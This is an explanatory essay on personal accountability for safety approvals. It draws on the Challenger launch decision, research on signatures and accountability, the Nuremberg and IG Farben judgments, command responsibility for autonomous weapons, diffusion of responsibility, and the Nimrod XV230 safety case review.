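The presidential commission that investigated the accident printed Kilminster's statement in its 1986 report. In it, he acknowledged that the O-rings would be 20 degrees Fahrenheit colder than on the coldest previous launch and called the temperature data inconclusive, yet he recommended launching. He did not mention that the company's engineers had advised against this a few hours earlier. The commission found that the senior NASA officials who gave the final permission never learned of that advice. They authorised the launch without knowingly accepting the risk that destroyed the shuttle, partly because the signed statement left out the engineers' advice.

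McDonald's refusal did not stop the launch, because NASA needed a signature from Thiokol and could accept someone else's. Suppose that each person eligible to approve a dangerous launch has a 90% chance of refusing. If only one person is eligible, a refusal stops the launch 90% of the time. If a manager can keep asking until someone agrees, refusals stop it only 59% of the time with five eligible people and 35% with ten. But if all ten must sign, at least one will refuse 89% of the time, even if each has only a 20% chance of refusing.

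These figures assume that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. One refusal may encourage the next person to refuse, or a manager may go straight to the colleague most likely to agree. Still, a right to refuse protects the crew much better when nobody else can sign instead. If someone else can sign, the right mainly spares the person who refused from having to defend an approval he thought wrong.

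Refusing to sign can still have some value if the next signer has to know about it. Kilminster already knew of the engineers' concerns, but the officials above him did not. If the procedure had required McDonald's refusal and reasons to accompany the recommendation, those officials could not have authorised the launch without knowing about the concerns. Objections that British duty holders put on record can serve a similar purpose.

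The people who refuse also need protection. After McDonald told the commission about the engineers' opposition, Thiokol moved him out of his job. The company reinstated him after pressure from Congress, and he led the redesign of the booster joints. Few engineers can expect Congress to intervene for them. The European Union's medicines directive offers a modest safeguard. It requires a manufacturer to give a Qualified Person the facilities to do the job, and to tell the regulator immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly. Neither duty prevents a company with two Qualified Persons from asking the second to certify a batch that the first has rejected. SUBSAFE's requirement to resolve dissent before certification makes this harder, provided that overruling a dissenter doesn't count as resolving the disagreement.

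### Whether signing changes conduct

A signature shows an inquiry whom to question, and it may also prevent some accidents if people behave more carefully when they sign. The best-known experiment on this seemed to show that even the position of the signature mattered. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people who signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form lied less than those who signed at the bottom. In the largest test, customers of a car insurer who signed first declared about 10% more miles, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums. Several government agencies moved the signature line on their forms.

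Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all five original researchers, found that signing first had no effect in five variations of the experiment with 4,559 people and a close repetition with 1,235. A year later Data Colada, a blog that checks psychological research, published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

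The failed experiments compared signing first with signing last, so they do not show that a promise of honesty is useless. In a much larger test, Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tried 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played a game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, so an oath can reduce some lying, depending on its wording. But someone who cheats in a tax game knows the true figure, whereas an official who signs a safety report without reading it, as happened in the Nimrod case, may not know whether it is true. An honesty oath helps with that only if it makes the signer read the report.

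Research on accountability comes closer to the signer's position. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people made judgements they expected to have to justify to someone. People thought hardest and most self-critically when they knew before forming an opinion that they would have to justify it, and did not know what the audience wanted to hear. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and was more interested in how people reached the decision than in the result.

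Without those conditions, accountability often made people worse judges. Those who knew their audience's opinion tended to adopt it, and those who had already committed themselves looked for arguments to defend their choice. Careful thought did not always help, because people who tried to consider everything sometimes gave weight to irrelevant information. Based on the same review, one would expect trouble at Thiokol, whose managers knew exactly which answer their customer wanted, and little careful judgment from an officer who first sees a file after the flight is scheduled.

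McDonald reacted as advocates of accountability would hope, warning NASA managers that evening that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched in such cold. Kilminster signed even though he faced the same prospect.

Newer evidence complicates the advice to judge people by how they decide. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different accountability rules. Forecasters who had to answer for their work were more accurate than those who did not, and answering for results improved accuracy more than answering for method. Those who answered for their method shared knowledge more usefully, and answering for both brought some of each benefit. In experiments with automated aids, the effect of accountability also depends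 on what people must answer for.

A forecaster in that tournament learned the outcome of one question after another and could adjust. Someone who signs off launches gets much less useful feedback. Challenger was destroyed on 28 January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. All 24 earlier crews had come home safely, so the people who approved those launches had a perfect record if judged by results alone, even though hot gas had damaged O-rings on several of the flights.

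## What the Nuremberg trials decided about individuals and organisations

People who want signers to be personally accountable often appeal to the trials of Nazi leaders, generals and industrialists that the Allies held at Nuremberg after the Second World War. They argue, roughly, that an organisation can act only through people, so every decision of a ministry or a company is also some person's act. In their view, it remains that person's act even if a superior ordered it or the work was divided among many people. They conclude that whoever signs an approval must answer for it and cannot tell an inquiry that "the organisation decided".

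Advocates of personal, non-transferable accountability usually cite the 1946 judgment of the International Military Tribunal, the court in which Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States tried 22 leading Nazis. The tribunal convicted 19 of them and sentenced 12 to death. American judges then held twelve further trials at Nuremberg, including three of industrialists. These are at least as relevant to the principle because the defendants had sat on boards and committees. The judgments support much of the case for personal accountability, but less than its advocates tend to assume.

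### Men and abstract entities

The best-known sentence of the 1946 judgment is that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". The tribunal was answering the defendants' lawyers, who had argued that international law governs only sovereign states and provides no punishment for individuals, and that the state's sovereignty protects anyone who carries out an "act of state". If so, Germany might owe reparations for invading Poland, but no German could go to prison for it.

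The judges rejected both claims. They noted that courts had long punished individuals for breaking the laws of war, and cited a recent American case about men who had landed in the United States to spy and commit sabotage. The Treaty of Versailles had also recognised the Allies' right to try individual Germans for war crimes after the First World War. The judges held that the protection international law sometimes gives to a state's representatives cannot cover acts that the same law condemns as criminal.

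The Nuremberg judgment supports the idea that a person who acts for an organisation has still acted, but it does not show that only people can be at fault. The judges wrote that international law imposes duties on individuals "as well as upon States", so states remained answerable too. Later in the same judgment, they declared several organisations criminal.

An organisation may also do wrong even though no person in it did. Suppose the designer of a chemical plant assumes that inspectors will test every valve, but the inspectors reasonably conclude from the drawings that testing one in ten is enough. A valve fails and workers die. People took every step that led to the deaths, yet an inquiry might find that each acted sensibly on what they knew, and that the fault lay in how the company passed on information.

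The judges also said that punishing individuals was the only way to enforce international law. They offered no evidence for this empirical claim. In 1946 no court could try a state for a crime, so they had little to compare individual punishment with.

### Office, orders and moral choice

The *Charter of the International Military Tribunal* (1945), which set up the court, ruled out two defences in advance. Under Article 7, a defendant's official position, even as head of state, neither freed him from responsibility nor reduced his punishment. Under Article 8, acting on the orders of his government or a superior did not free him from responsibility either, though the judges could reduce his punishment if justice required.

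The two articles belong together because if subordinates could point to their orders, and those who gave the orders could point to the state, nobody would be left to punish. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, later listed both excuses in *Nuremberg in Retrospect* among four doctrines that the German leaders had invoked. He thought it hard to devise a set of doctrines that would encourage aggression more.

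Hitler was dead by the time of the Nuremberg trials, so the defendants could easily blame him for everything. The judges held that Hitler could not have waged aggressive war alone. He needed statesmen, generals, diplomats and businessmen, and those who cooperated knowing his aims became parties to his plan. This is a strong answer to anyone who claims that a superior made the real decision, but it applies only to people who knew what they were helping to do.

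The judges also qualified the rule on orders. They wrote that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible", not whether an order existed. Article 8 seems to make orders relevant only to the sentence, but under this test someone with no real choice might not be guilty at all. The best way to reconcile the two is to say that an order is never an excuse in itself, but the threat behind it may be. The American judges in the IG Farben case took this approach, treating an order as a complete defence if it left the recipient no other moral choice.

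In the trial of commanders of SS killing squads, the judges held that the threat of a few days' confinement did not excuse killing a person known to be innocent. They added that duress is an excuse only while the threat lasts. By that standard, very few people who sign safety documents have lacked a moral choice. A manager at Morton Thiokol who feared losing NASA's business was under pressure, but could still have refused to recommend launching Challenger, as Allan McDonald did.

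The analogy with Nuremberg is weaker in ordinary cases, because it is more reasonable to defer when the wrong is less obvious. A soldier told to shoot prisoners can see that the order is wrong, but a young engineer told to use a smaller safety margin may have good reason to think that the chief engineer knows better. Orders may therefore excuse some lesser wrongs even though they cannot excuse mass murder.

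### What Keitel signed

Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel headed the High Command of the German armed forces from 1938. He had no authority to command the army, navy or air force, and his office was in effect Hitler's military staff. Much of the case against him was therefore based on documents.

In September 1941 Keitel issued an order in which he wrote of taking 50 or 100 lives in the occupied Soviet Union for every German killed. That December he signed the "Night and Fog" decree, under which German forces secretly took civilians from occupied countries to Germany so that their families would never learn what had happened to them. In 1942 he circulated Hitler's order to kill Allied commandos even if they tried to surrender.

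Keitel's defence was that he was a soldier and had obeyed orders. His counsel told the International Military Tribunal in July 1946 that German admirals and generals thought it impossible to criticise a superior's order in front of subordinates, even when they had scruples about it. Keitel said he had sometimes objected in private. When Admiral Canaris, the head of military intelligence, protested that new rules for Soviet prisoners of war broke international law, Keitel wrote on the protest that he approved of the measures and backed them. He testified that he had really agreed with Canaris, and had argued with Hitler and lost.

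Keitel's account may have been true, but it did not help him. The troops received orders issued on his authority, with no sign of his doubts. The judges found no mitigating circumstances. They held that superior orders could not lessen the punishment for crimes so shocking, committed consciously and without military excuse. They convicted him on all four counts and sentenced him to death.

Keitel's conviction rested on more than his signatures. He had attended the meetings at which Hitler planned several invasions. He admitted that he had not believed the commando order to be legal, yet he reaffirmed it after the Normandy landings and later extended it to Allied missions fighting alongside partisans. The signatures mattered because they proved that he had approved the orders knowing what they meant.

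The case of Ernst Kaltenbrunner, who ran the head office of the SS security services, shows how the judges treated signatures. He denied having signed a very large number of orders that carried his name. His name was stamped or typed on most of them. The judges thought it inconceivable that it could have appeared so often, on matters of such importance, without his authority. They did not need to find that he had personally read or signed each order, but they also relied on evidence that he controlled the organisation and knew of its crimes.

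Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy until 1941, signed decrees that forced German citizenship on certain groups of Poles, and his office helped distribute orders connected with war crimes. The judges convicted him of crimes against peace. Despite his rank and the decrees he had signed, they acquitted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity because the evidence did not connect him with those crimes closely enough.

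### The organisations that the judges declared criminal

People who cite Nuremberg usually leave out the part of the judgment about organisations. Article 9 of the Charter allowed the court to declare a group criminal when trying one of its members. Under Article 10, the four powers could then prosecute other members for membership alone, and those members could not dispute that the group was criminal. The occupation law for Germany allowed penalties up to death.

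The prosecution asked the judges to declare criminal organisations with millions of members. The Nazi Party's Leadership Corps alone had at least 600,000 by the prosecution's definition. The judges called the procedure far-reaching and novel, and warned that it could cause great injustice. They began from the principle that criminal guilt is personal and that courts should avoid mass punishment. They held that a criminal organisation must be a group bound together for a common purpose and formed or used to commit crimes. Any declaration should exclude members who had not known of the organisation's criminal purposes and those the state had drafted into it, unless they had personally taken part in crimes.

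| Organisation | Declared criminal? | Main limit or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership Corps of the Nazi Party | Yes, in part | Covered senior and local leaders, but not the lowest ranks |
| Gestapo and SD (secret police and security service) | Yes | Left out Gestapo clerks, typists and cleaners |
| SS | Yes | Left out men drafted without any choice who had committed no crimes |
| SA (storm troopers) | No | After a purge in 1934, members did not generally join in the crimes or know of them |
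| Reich Cabinet | No | Had not acted as a group after 1937, and was small enough to try one by one |
| General Staff and High Command | No | About 130 holders of senior posts, not a group that anyone joined |

When the judges declared an organisation criminal, they applied the declaration only to members who had joined or stayed knowing of the crimes, or who had taken part in them. They excluded anyone who had left before the war began on 1 September 1939.

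The judges' refusal to declare the High Command a criminal organisation bears most directly on people who hold safety posts. The judges reasoned that an officer promoted to command an army knew he had reached a high rank, but not that he was joining an organisation, so the post alone could not make him guilty. They still called these officers a disgrace to their profession and urged that the guilty among them be tried individually. The Soviet judge, Iona Nikitchenko, dissented. He thought it incomprehensible to describe the generals' crimes so fully and then refuse to call the High Command criminal, and he would have condemned the cabinet too.

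The declarations' main practical use was against members, because later courts would not have to prove again what the organisation had done. The judges left out the cabinet partly because at most 23 living members were still untried, so a declaration would save no work. The declarations did not make an organisation answer as a body, as modern organisational liability does with a company or state. Nobody fined the SS or ordered it to reform, since the Allies had already abolished it. Nuremberg therefore offers little guidance on how to hold a company to account alongside the people who ran it.

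### The directors of IG Farben

The managers of IG Farben, a German chemical company, built a factory at Auschwitz and used concentration-camp prisoners as labour. According to the judgment of the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg, *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), the firm employed 187,700 people in 1942 and held stakes in about 900 other companies. American prosecutors charged 24 of its managers, one of whom was too ill to stand trial. The other 23 included the chairman of the supervisory board and nearly all of the managing board. The charges covered aggressive war, plunder in occupied countries, slave labour and conspiracy, and three of the men were also charged with belonging to the SS.

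I.G. Farben itself was not on trial. The Nuremberg Military Tribunal noted that the company could not face criminal penalties in the case, and used its name only for the instrument through which people had acted. Lindner's *A History of the I.G. Farben Trial* explains that the Allies had confiscated the company in November 1945 and decided to dissolve it. They did this by administrative order, without a verdict against the company, whereas its managers received a full trial.

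Defence counsel reminded the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that criminal guilt is personal, and argued that big German companies lawfully and customarily divided the managing board's work among its members. Counsel said that each manager was fully occupied with his own field and could rely on his colleagues, whom the firm had chosen for their character and skill. He had no duty to check on them without a reason. When a colleague reported to the board, the others could assume that he knew the subject better than they did, and they could judge only what he told them. Finally, counsel argued that people can commit these crimes only deliberately, never through negligence.

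The judges accepted some of this. A man was not responsible merely because he sat on the managing board when the company did something criminal. But he could not use the company's structure to gain immunity for illegal acts that he had directed, advised, aided or ordered. The prosecution had to prove that each defendant took part in an illegal act himself, or knew of it and approved it. The judges required "some positive conduct", such as ordering, approving or authorising.

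To be guilty, a manager also had to know the facts that made his act criminal. This mattered most in the plunder cases, because Farben had often taken over foreign firms through contracts that looked lawful. A manager was guilty in these cases only if he actually knew that the owners were giving up their property against their will during the occupation.

The cases of two Farben board members show how the test worked. Georg von Schnitzler personally presented Farben's demands to the French dye industry, supervised the later talks and signed the agreement that forced the French to hand over 51% of their business. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal found him guilty of plunder. Fritz Gajewski had played no active part in any of the takeovers. The case against him rested on his regular attendance at meetings where colleagues discussed, planned or approved them. The judges did not find in the minutes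 the approval that a conviction required, and they acquitted him.

The distinction is sound for criminal law, but it makes silent committee members harder to convict, because only those who speak up and vote leave evidence that they approved. A company that wanted to protect its directors would therefore keep minutes with little detail. The judges complained that the record had large gaps about when and where the company had set its policies, and that it did not clearly show that the board had heard the facts that made those policies criminal. They held that the prosecution still had to prove its case, even where someone had destroyed the records.

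The court acquitted all 23 managers of aggressive war and conspiracy. It convicted 13 of plunder, slave labour or both, with sentences of between 18 months and eight years, and acquitted the other ten on all counts. It also cleared the three managers charged with SS membership of that charge, although the earlier court had declared the SS a criminal organisation.

The judges wrote that Farben had followed closely after the German army in plundering occupied Europe, but that attributing its guilt to particular people was a different question. This is hard to reconcile with the first premise of the Nuremberg argument. Farben had acted only through people, yet the judges, who were sure it had done wrong, could not trace all of that wrong to particular people.

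### Hebert's disagreement

Paul Hebert, one of the three judges on the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, thought the other two had been too lenient. He agreed with the acquittals on the charge of aggressive war, but wrote a separate opinion arguing that Farben had kept much freedom of action under the Nazis, collaborated without reserve and expected rewards in return. He thought this tended to refute the claim that the regime had coerced the managers, a claim his colleagues seemed to him to have accepted.

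Hebert dissented outright on slave labour. The majority had accepted that the regime's labour policy left most of the managers no moral choice, and convicted only the five men it found had taken part willingly. Hebert rejected that defence and would have convicted every member of the managing board, because the board had approved the use of forced labour as company policy.

The disagreement was about two questions that also arise in safety inquiries. The first is whether pressure from above had left the managers no choice. Hebert's view is more convincing here, at least for a company powerful enough to influence the government's own programmes. The second is whether an investigator may infer each director's approval from the policy that the board followed. There are good reasons to require evidence about each man before sending him to prison, but Hebert's approach is the better guide when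 accountability means having to explain a decision. A director who sat on the board throughout can fairly be asked what he knew about the workforce and what he did about it, whether or not his answer would convict him.

The small number of convictions may also reflect these particular judges. Telford Taylor, the chief prosecutor for the American trials, called the evidence the strongest in any of the industrialists' cases and complained that it had made little impression on two of the judges. Josiah DuBois, who led the Farben prosecution, wrote that the sentences would have pleased a chicken thief. The defendants and their lawyers, by contrast, complained of victors' justice. Lindner observes that later writers have tended to side with either the prosecution or the defence. The ten acquittals are therefore poor evidence of how far personal guilt can extend within a company, though the requirement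 of approval with knowledge does not depend on them.

### Deliberate crimes and careless approvals

The greatest difference between Nuremberg and a safety inquiry is what the people involved intended. Keitel knew that the commando order would kill prisoners, and von Schnitzler knew that the French did not want to sell. The officials who signed off the Nimrod's safety case neither wanted the aircraft to catch fire nor knew that it would.

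Daniel Duncan, the engineer in the Hyatt Regency case, would probably have been acquitted under the Farben test. Approving the fatal change to the walkways was positive conduct, but without the calculations he did not know that the joints were too weak. He still lost his licence, because Missouri did not have to prove a deliberate crime, and people who sign off on designs are often at fault simply for not knowing about a danger.

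IG Farben's lawyers argued that a board member could rely on his colleagues unless he had a reason to doubt them. Safety rules often require the person who signs to have grounds for trust first. In the European Union, for example, the Qualified Person who certifies a batch of medicine needs continuing assurance that the company's quality system is reliable. A Qualified Person who waited for a reason to doubt, as the Farben directors did, would already be in breach.

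Knowledge also affects guilt differently. At Nuremberg, a man was guilty of approving an order because he knew what it would do. A duty holder is supposed to know that an activity may kill someone, since the purpose of signing is to accept that risk. Knowing the risk does not make the duty holder guilty, provided that it was tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and it is worse for an officer to sign without knowing the risk.

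The analogy therefore supports a duty to explain a decision more than it supports blame for it. It is a good reply to an official who refuses to explain an approval on the grounds that a superior wanted it, colleagues shared the work or the ministry made the decision. It does not justify inferring guilt from a signature or job title alone. Criminal guilt requires evidence of what the signer did and knew, while outside criminal law blame can also rest on what the signer should have found out. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine with its own conditions.

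### From human machines to autonomous weapons

Jens David Ohlin (2016), a law professor at Cornell, argues in *The Combatant's Stance* that the post-war trials can also settle who is accountable when a weapon chooses its own targets. In his view, lawyers of that period developed ways to convict people who committed crimes through an organisation that worked like a machine, and the same reasoning applies to an actual machine.

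The image of the machine goes back to cases such as the one on Borkum, a German island where soldiers and civilians beat and then killed the crew of an American bomber in 1944. The prosecutor could not show who had caused which injury, and he described the accused as cogs in a wheel of murder that could not turn without all of them. In 1961 an Israeli court reversed the image when it tried Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. It held that he had driven the machine and was not merely a cog in it.

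The German jurist Claus Roxin built a legal doctrine on that case. A man who uses a gun to kill is the killer, and so is one who manipulates a small child into doing it. Roxin argued that someone can use a whole organisation in the same way if it carries out his orders as a matter of course and its members are replaceable, so that if one guard refuses, another steps in. The person at the top then commits the crime through the organisation and is not merely an accomplice.

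Ohlin points out that a weapon meets both conditions more literally than any bureaucracy, because it executes the commander's instructions and its parts are replaceable by definition. This holds even if an autonomous weapon makes decisions of its own, such as which vehicle to attack, since the commander needs to control whether the crime happens, not every detail of how. The officials under Eichmann also used their discretion, which is why leaders need organisations for crimes on that scale.

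Many legal systems once held that a person could commit a crime through someone else only if that other person was innocent, like the child. Germany's highest criminal court abandoned this requirement in 1988, and the statute of the International Criminal Court does not include it. A court can therefore hold a person responsible under the doctrine without deciding whether a sophisticated machine could itself be to blame. Ohlin expects that enemy soldiers may one day have to attribute goals and beliefs to such a weapon to predict what it will do, but he argues that this would not change the commander's guilt.

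The argument works well for a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, but Ohlin accepts that such cases will probably be rare. The argument works less well when the commander orders a lawful attack and the weapon hits a school bus. Eichmann's subordinates committed crimes by carrying out his orders, whereas the weapon did what would be a crime because it failed to carry out the commander's. Replaceable parts and automatic obedience do not show that the commander controlled an outcome nobody wanted.

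Ohlin regards this as the main unsolved problem and treats it as one of recklessness, in which a commander uses the weapon despite knowing of a serious risk that its use will violate the laws of war. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can ever be enough. Even where it is, international law has no lesser offence comparable to manslaughter, so a court would have to either acquit the reckless commander or convict them of the same war crime as someone who murders prisoners.

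Ohlin considers two remedies. The first is for courts to treat the reckless commander as an accomplice, but an accomplice must help somebody who commits the crime, and here only the weapon could fill that role. The second is a new, less serious offence of recklessly committing an international crime. Ohlin doubts that the states governing the court will readily change its list of crimes, though he thinks they will have to once such weapons are in use. The new offence would still not cover a commander who had no idea that the weapon might go wrong, even if a proper test would easily have revealed the risk.

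## How accountability is diluted

Dilution happens when a decision is spread over so many people that no investigator can show who answers for it. An inquiry into an accident may be sure that an organisation did wrong but, as with IG Farben, be unable to trace all of the wrongdoing to particular people. This can happen even when nobody has hidden anything.

Ten signers can each be fully accountable for the same release, so adding signers does not by itself dilute accountability. Accountability is diluted when the records do not show what each signer decided, which protects the signers after a crash. It is also diluted when each signer leaves the checking to the other nine, which makes a crash more likely.

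### The problem of many hands

Suppose a ministry loses an aircraft after one official cuts the inspection budget, another postpones a modification, a third keeps the aircraft in service five years longer than planned, and a fourth sends it on harder missions. Together these decisions caused the loss, but no single one looks decisive, because each official can truthfully say that his own would have done no harm if the others had decided differently. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands.

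Thompson thought that the usual solutions, such as blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) adds that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and that the search for anyone else responsible often ends there. Blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all. Thompson preferred to ask what each official had personally caused and whether that official had acted willingly.

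Under his own test, people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause it, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. He suggests applying the test to specific events, such as somebody's decision to skip a usual precaution when drilling the well, rather than to "the oil spill" as a whole, which perhaps nobody caused. He also limits the excuse of ignorance. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a particular crew would ignore a particular procedure, because any competent executive knows that crews sometimes do and should guard against it.

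Thompson admits that this does not solve everything. The harm may be far greater than the sum of the individual faults, so an inquiry can assign all the blame that people deserve without accounting for the whole disaster. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which at least some of them are responsible for different features of it. The officials in the example have fragmented responsibility, which an inquiry looking for a single culprit could mistake for a void.

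### Leaving it to someone else

John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) provides the classic evidence that people do less when others could act. They had 72 New York University students discuss college life over an intercom from separate rooms. The other voices each student heard were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. The students could not hear how anyone else reacted.

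Eighty-five percent of the students who thought that only they could hear the seizure went for help before it ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander feels less duty to act, and less blame for not acting, because others share it. Indifference does not explain the result, since many who stayed in their rooms were visibly upset.

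The rates also imply that four additional bystanders would not have improved the victim's chance of getting help. A lone bystander went for help 85% of the time. If two people each independently have a 62% chance of going, the chance that at least one of them will is 86%. For five people at 31%, it is 84%.

Only 13 students were in each of the smallest and largest conditions, and later work has narrowed the finding. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of decades of experiments and confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found the effect weaker in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely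 when more people were there.

A safety review is more like the intercom experiments than a public fight. In a public fight, everyone can see the danger and whether anyone has acted. A reviewer reads a file alone, without knowing whether colleagues have read it properly, and the file may not look dangerous. But unlike the students in the experiments, reviewers are paid to check and have usually agreed to do so. The experiments give good reason to expect some slackening among reviewers, but no way to estimate how much.

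### When three reviewers are worse than one

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of the errors in a safety case. Three such reviewers working independently would miss only the errors that all three overlook, or 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). That share rises if each reviewer relaxes because the other two will be checking.

| Reviewers | Errors each one catches | Errors they miss together | Missed out of 1,000 |
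|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 20% | 200 |
| Three | 80% | 0.8% | 8 |
| Three | 60% | 6.4% | 64 |
| Three | 40% | 21.6% | 216 |

If three reviewers each catch only 40% of the errors, together they do worse than one careful reviewer, at three times the cost. But they have to become much less careful for this to happen, because three reviewers still do better than one if each catches more than about 41.5% of the errors. The example therefore does not show that a second or third review is generally a mistake.

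The assumption that the reviewers work independently matters more. Suppose they all receive the same file, and whoever compiled it left out 10% of the errors, so that no reviewer can find those errors however careful they are. Three reviewers who each catch 80% of all errors would then miss slightly over 10% between them, rather than the 0.8% that independence would imply.

### The Nimrod safety case

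Both weaknesses contributed to the loss of the RAF Nimrod XV230 in 2006. Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the loss for two years and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire on the aircraft to design flaws that manufacturers introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed these flaws and saved the aircraft.

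Three organisations worked on that safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, identified and assessed the hazards in the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team dealt with the remaining hazards in the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. On paper this was a sound arrangement, with an expert author, an informed customer and an outsider to check them both.

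BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot duct that probably ignited the fuel, was both. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished, and according to Haddon-Cave it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ then signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The project team also signed it off, without reading the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard as tolerable.

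Dilution helps to explain why nobody detected that BAE Systems had withheld the figures, but it does not excuse the company, which chose to withhold them. Each organisation could take comfort from the involvement of the other two, and all three believed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe anyway. QinetiQ's approval was worse than no approval, because it reassured people even though QinetiQ had caught nothing.

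In June 2003 the leader of the project team, Group Captain George Baber, signed a progress report to a senior airworthiness committee stating that QinetiQ had become the "Independent Safety Assessor". Haddon-Cave found that the team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, and that QinetiQ never clarified its role. The committee therefore had reason to believe that an independent assessor was in place when there was none.

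Hiring the manufacturer was defensible, since few people knew the aircraft better, but the ministry was wrong to give up its own ability to judge the result. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, advises any organisation that must outsource to remain an "intelligent customer" and "not to outsource your thinking". If the project team had asked for a count of open hazards and looked at the worst of them, it would have found H73 without repeating the manufacturer's work.

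### Committees, postings and audits

The project team worked in a ministry where it was becoming unclear who was responsible for airworthiness, meaning an aircraft's fitness to fly safely. In the 1990s a single senior officer, the Chief Engineer RAF, had overall responsibility for it across the air force. The ministry abolished that post in 2000 while merging the support organisations of the navy, army and air force. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the review's chapter on these years, Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded that responsibility for risk had become so dispersed that there was "everyone involved but no-one responsible".

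Committees held much of the responsibility for safety. In 1999 a working group on the ministry's safety structures agreed that lines of accountability should be short and clear, and that one duty holder should unambiguously own each risk. Its members could not agree on an organisation to provide this, and their proposal for a single safety authority was not carried out. According to Haddon-Cave, the only concrete change seems to have been that a committee of ministers became one chaired by an official. By 2005 the ministry's own aviation safety centre was describing the system as "confusing and seemingly dysfunctional".

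A committee can also lose authority while keeping its name. The Chief Engineer had chaired the airworthiness committee to which Baber reported. By January 2004 its chair was a group captain, three ranks lower, and that year officials seriously discussed abolishing it. Baber argued successfully for keeping it. Haddon-Cave warns that consensus can give false comfort, and says he would rather have an awkward person at the back of the room.

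Removing layers of management did not strengthen accountability. In April 2005 the ministry removed the two-star officer between team leaders and the four-star chief who delegated safety authority to them. This shortened the chain, but the chief had to supervise far more people and often knew little about aircraft engineering. Haddon-Cave held that anyone who delegates this authority has a personal duty, which they cannot delegate, to make sure that the recipient is using it properly. A short chain preserves accountability only if the person at the top has the time and knowledge to perform that duty.

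Frequent changes of post spread decisions over time as well as between people. General Sir Sam Cowan, the first Chief of Defence Logistics, set his new organisation a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. He told the review that he alone had chosen the figure and had not assessed its overall risks, because staff would assess each measure separately. By mid-2002 there were more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. Even if staff had found each one harmless, nobody had asked whether the aircraft's engineers could cope with all of them at once.

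Cowan left that August, having achieved 5.6 of the 20 percentage points. His successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, told the review that he had "no idea" whether the rest was possible. He had not chosen the target, but the government had already published it, and he felt obliged to "salute smartly and get on with it". He thought that whoever accepted such a target should stay in post long enough to deliver it. Cowan had set the target and left the assessment of risk to later decisions, but Pledger, who made those decisions, treated the target as settled.

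At lower levels, ambitious officers on two-year tours earned promotion by delivering visible savings. The management consultancy McKinsey had recommended that team leaders stay for five years, but not all did. Baber's own line managers between 2002 and 2005 were a navigator, a supply officer, a pilot and finally an engineer. The first three could hardly have questioned his technical judgement, and none stayed long enough to learn how.

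Compliance with procedures replaced that judgement. In February 2004 auditors called the Nimrod team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust". In September 2005 other auditors praised the way the team managed its hazard log, the database of dangers that included H73. These audits mostly tested whether staff were following procedures, and a team can follow the procedure for rating hazards and still misrate the most important one. The 2003 letter that gave Baber his authority reflected similar priorities, placing airworthiness last in its 31 paragraphs.

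In the 1990s, by contrast, the Chief Engineer held reviews in which he personally questioned the officers in charge of each type of aircraft, who had to justify its airworthiness in front of him. One former official recalled that anyone who did not know exactly what was happening to their fleet would get "skinned alive". It is harder to bluff an experienced engineer than to complete a checklist, although reviews this intimidating can also make people hide problems out of fear.

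### The ten people named

Haddon-Cave blamed individuals as well as the system. He named ten people, five from the MOD, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* quotes his standard, which was to criticise individuals only where this was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest". He judged them by what was reasonable to expect at the time from someone of their rank and role. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* summarises the criticisms.

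| Post | Haddon-Cave's main criticism |
|---|---|
| First Chief of Defence Logistics | Imposed the 20% target without enough thought for safety |
| Second Chief of Defence Logistics | Did not question whether the target was still realistic |
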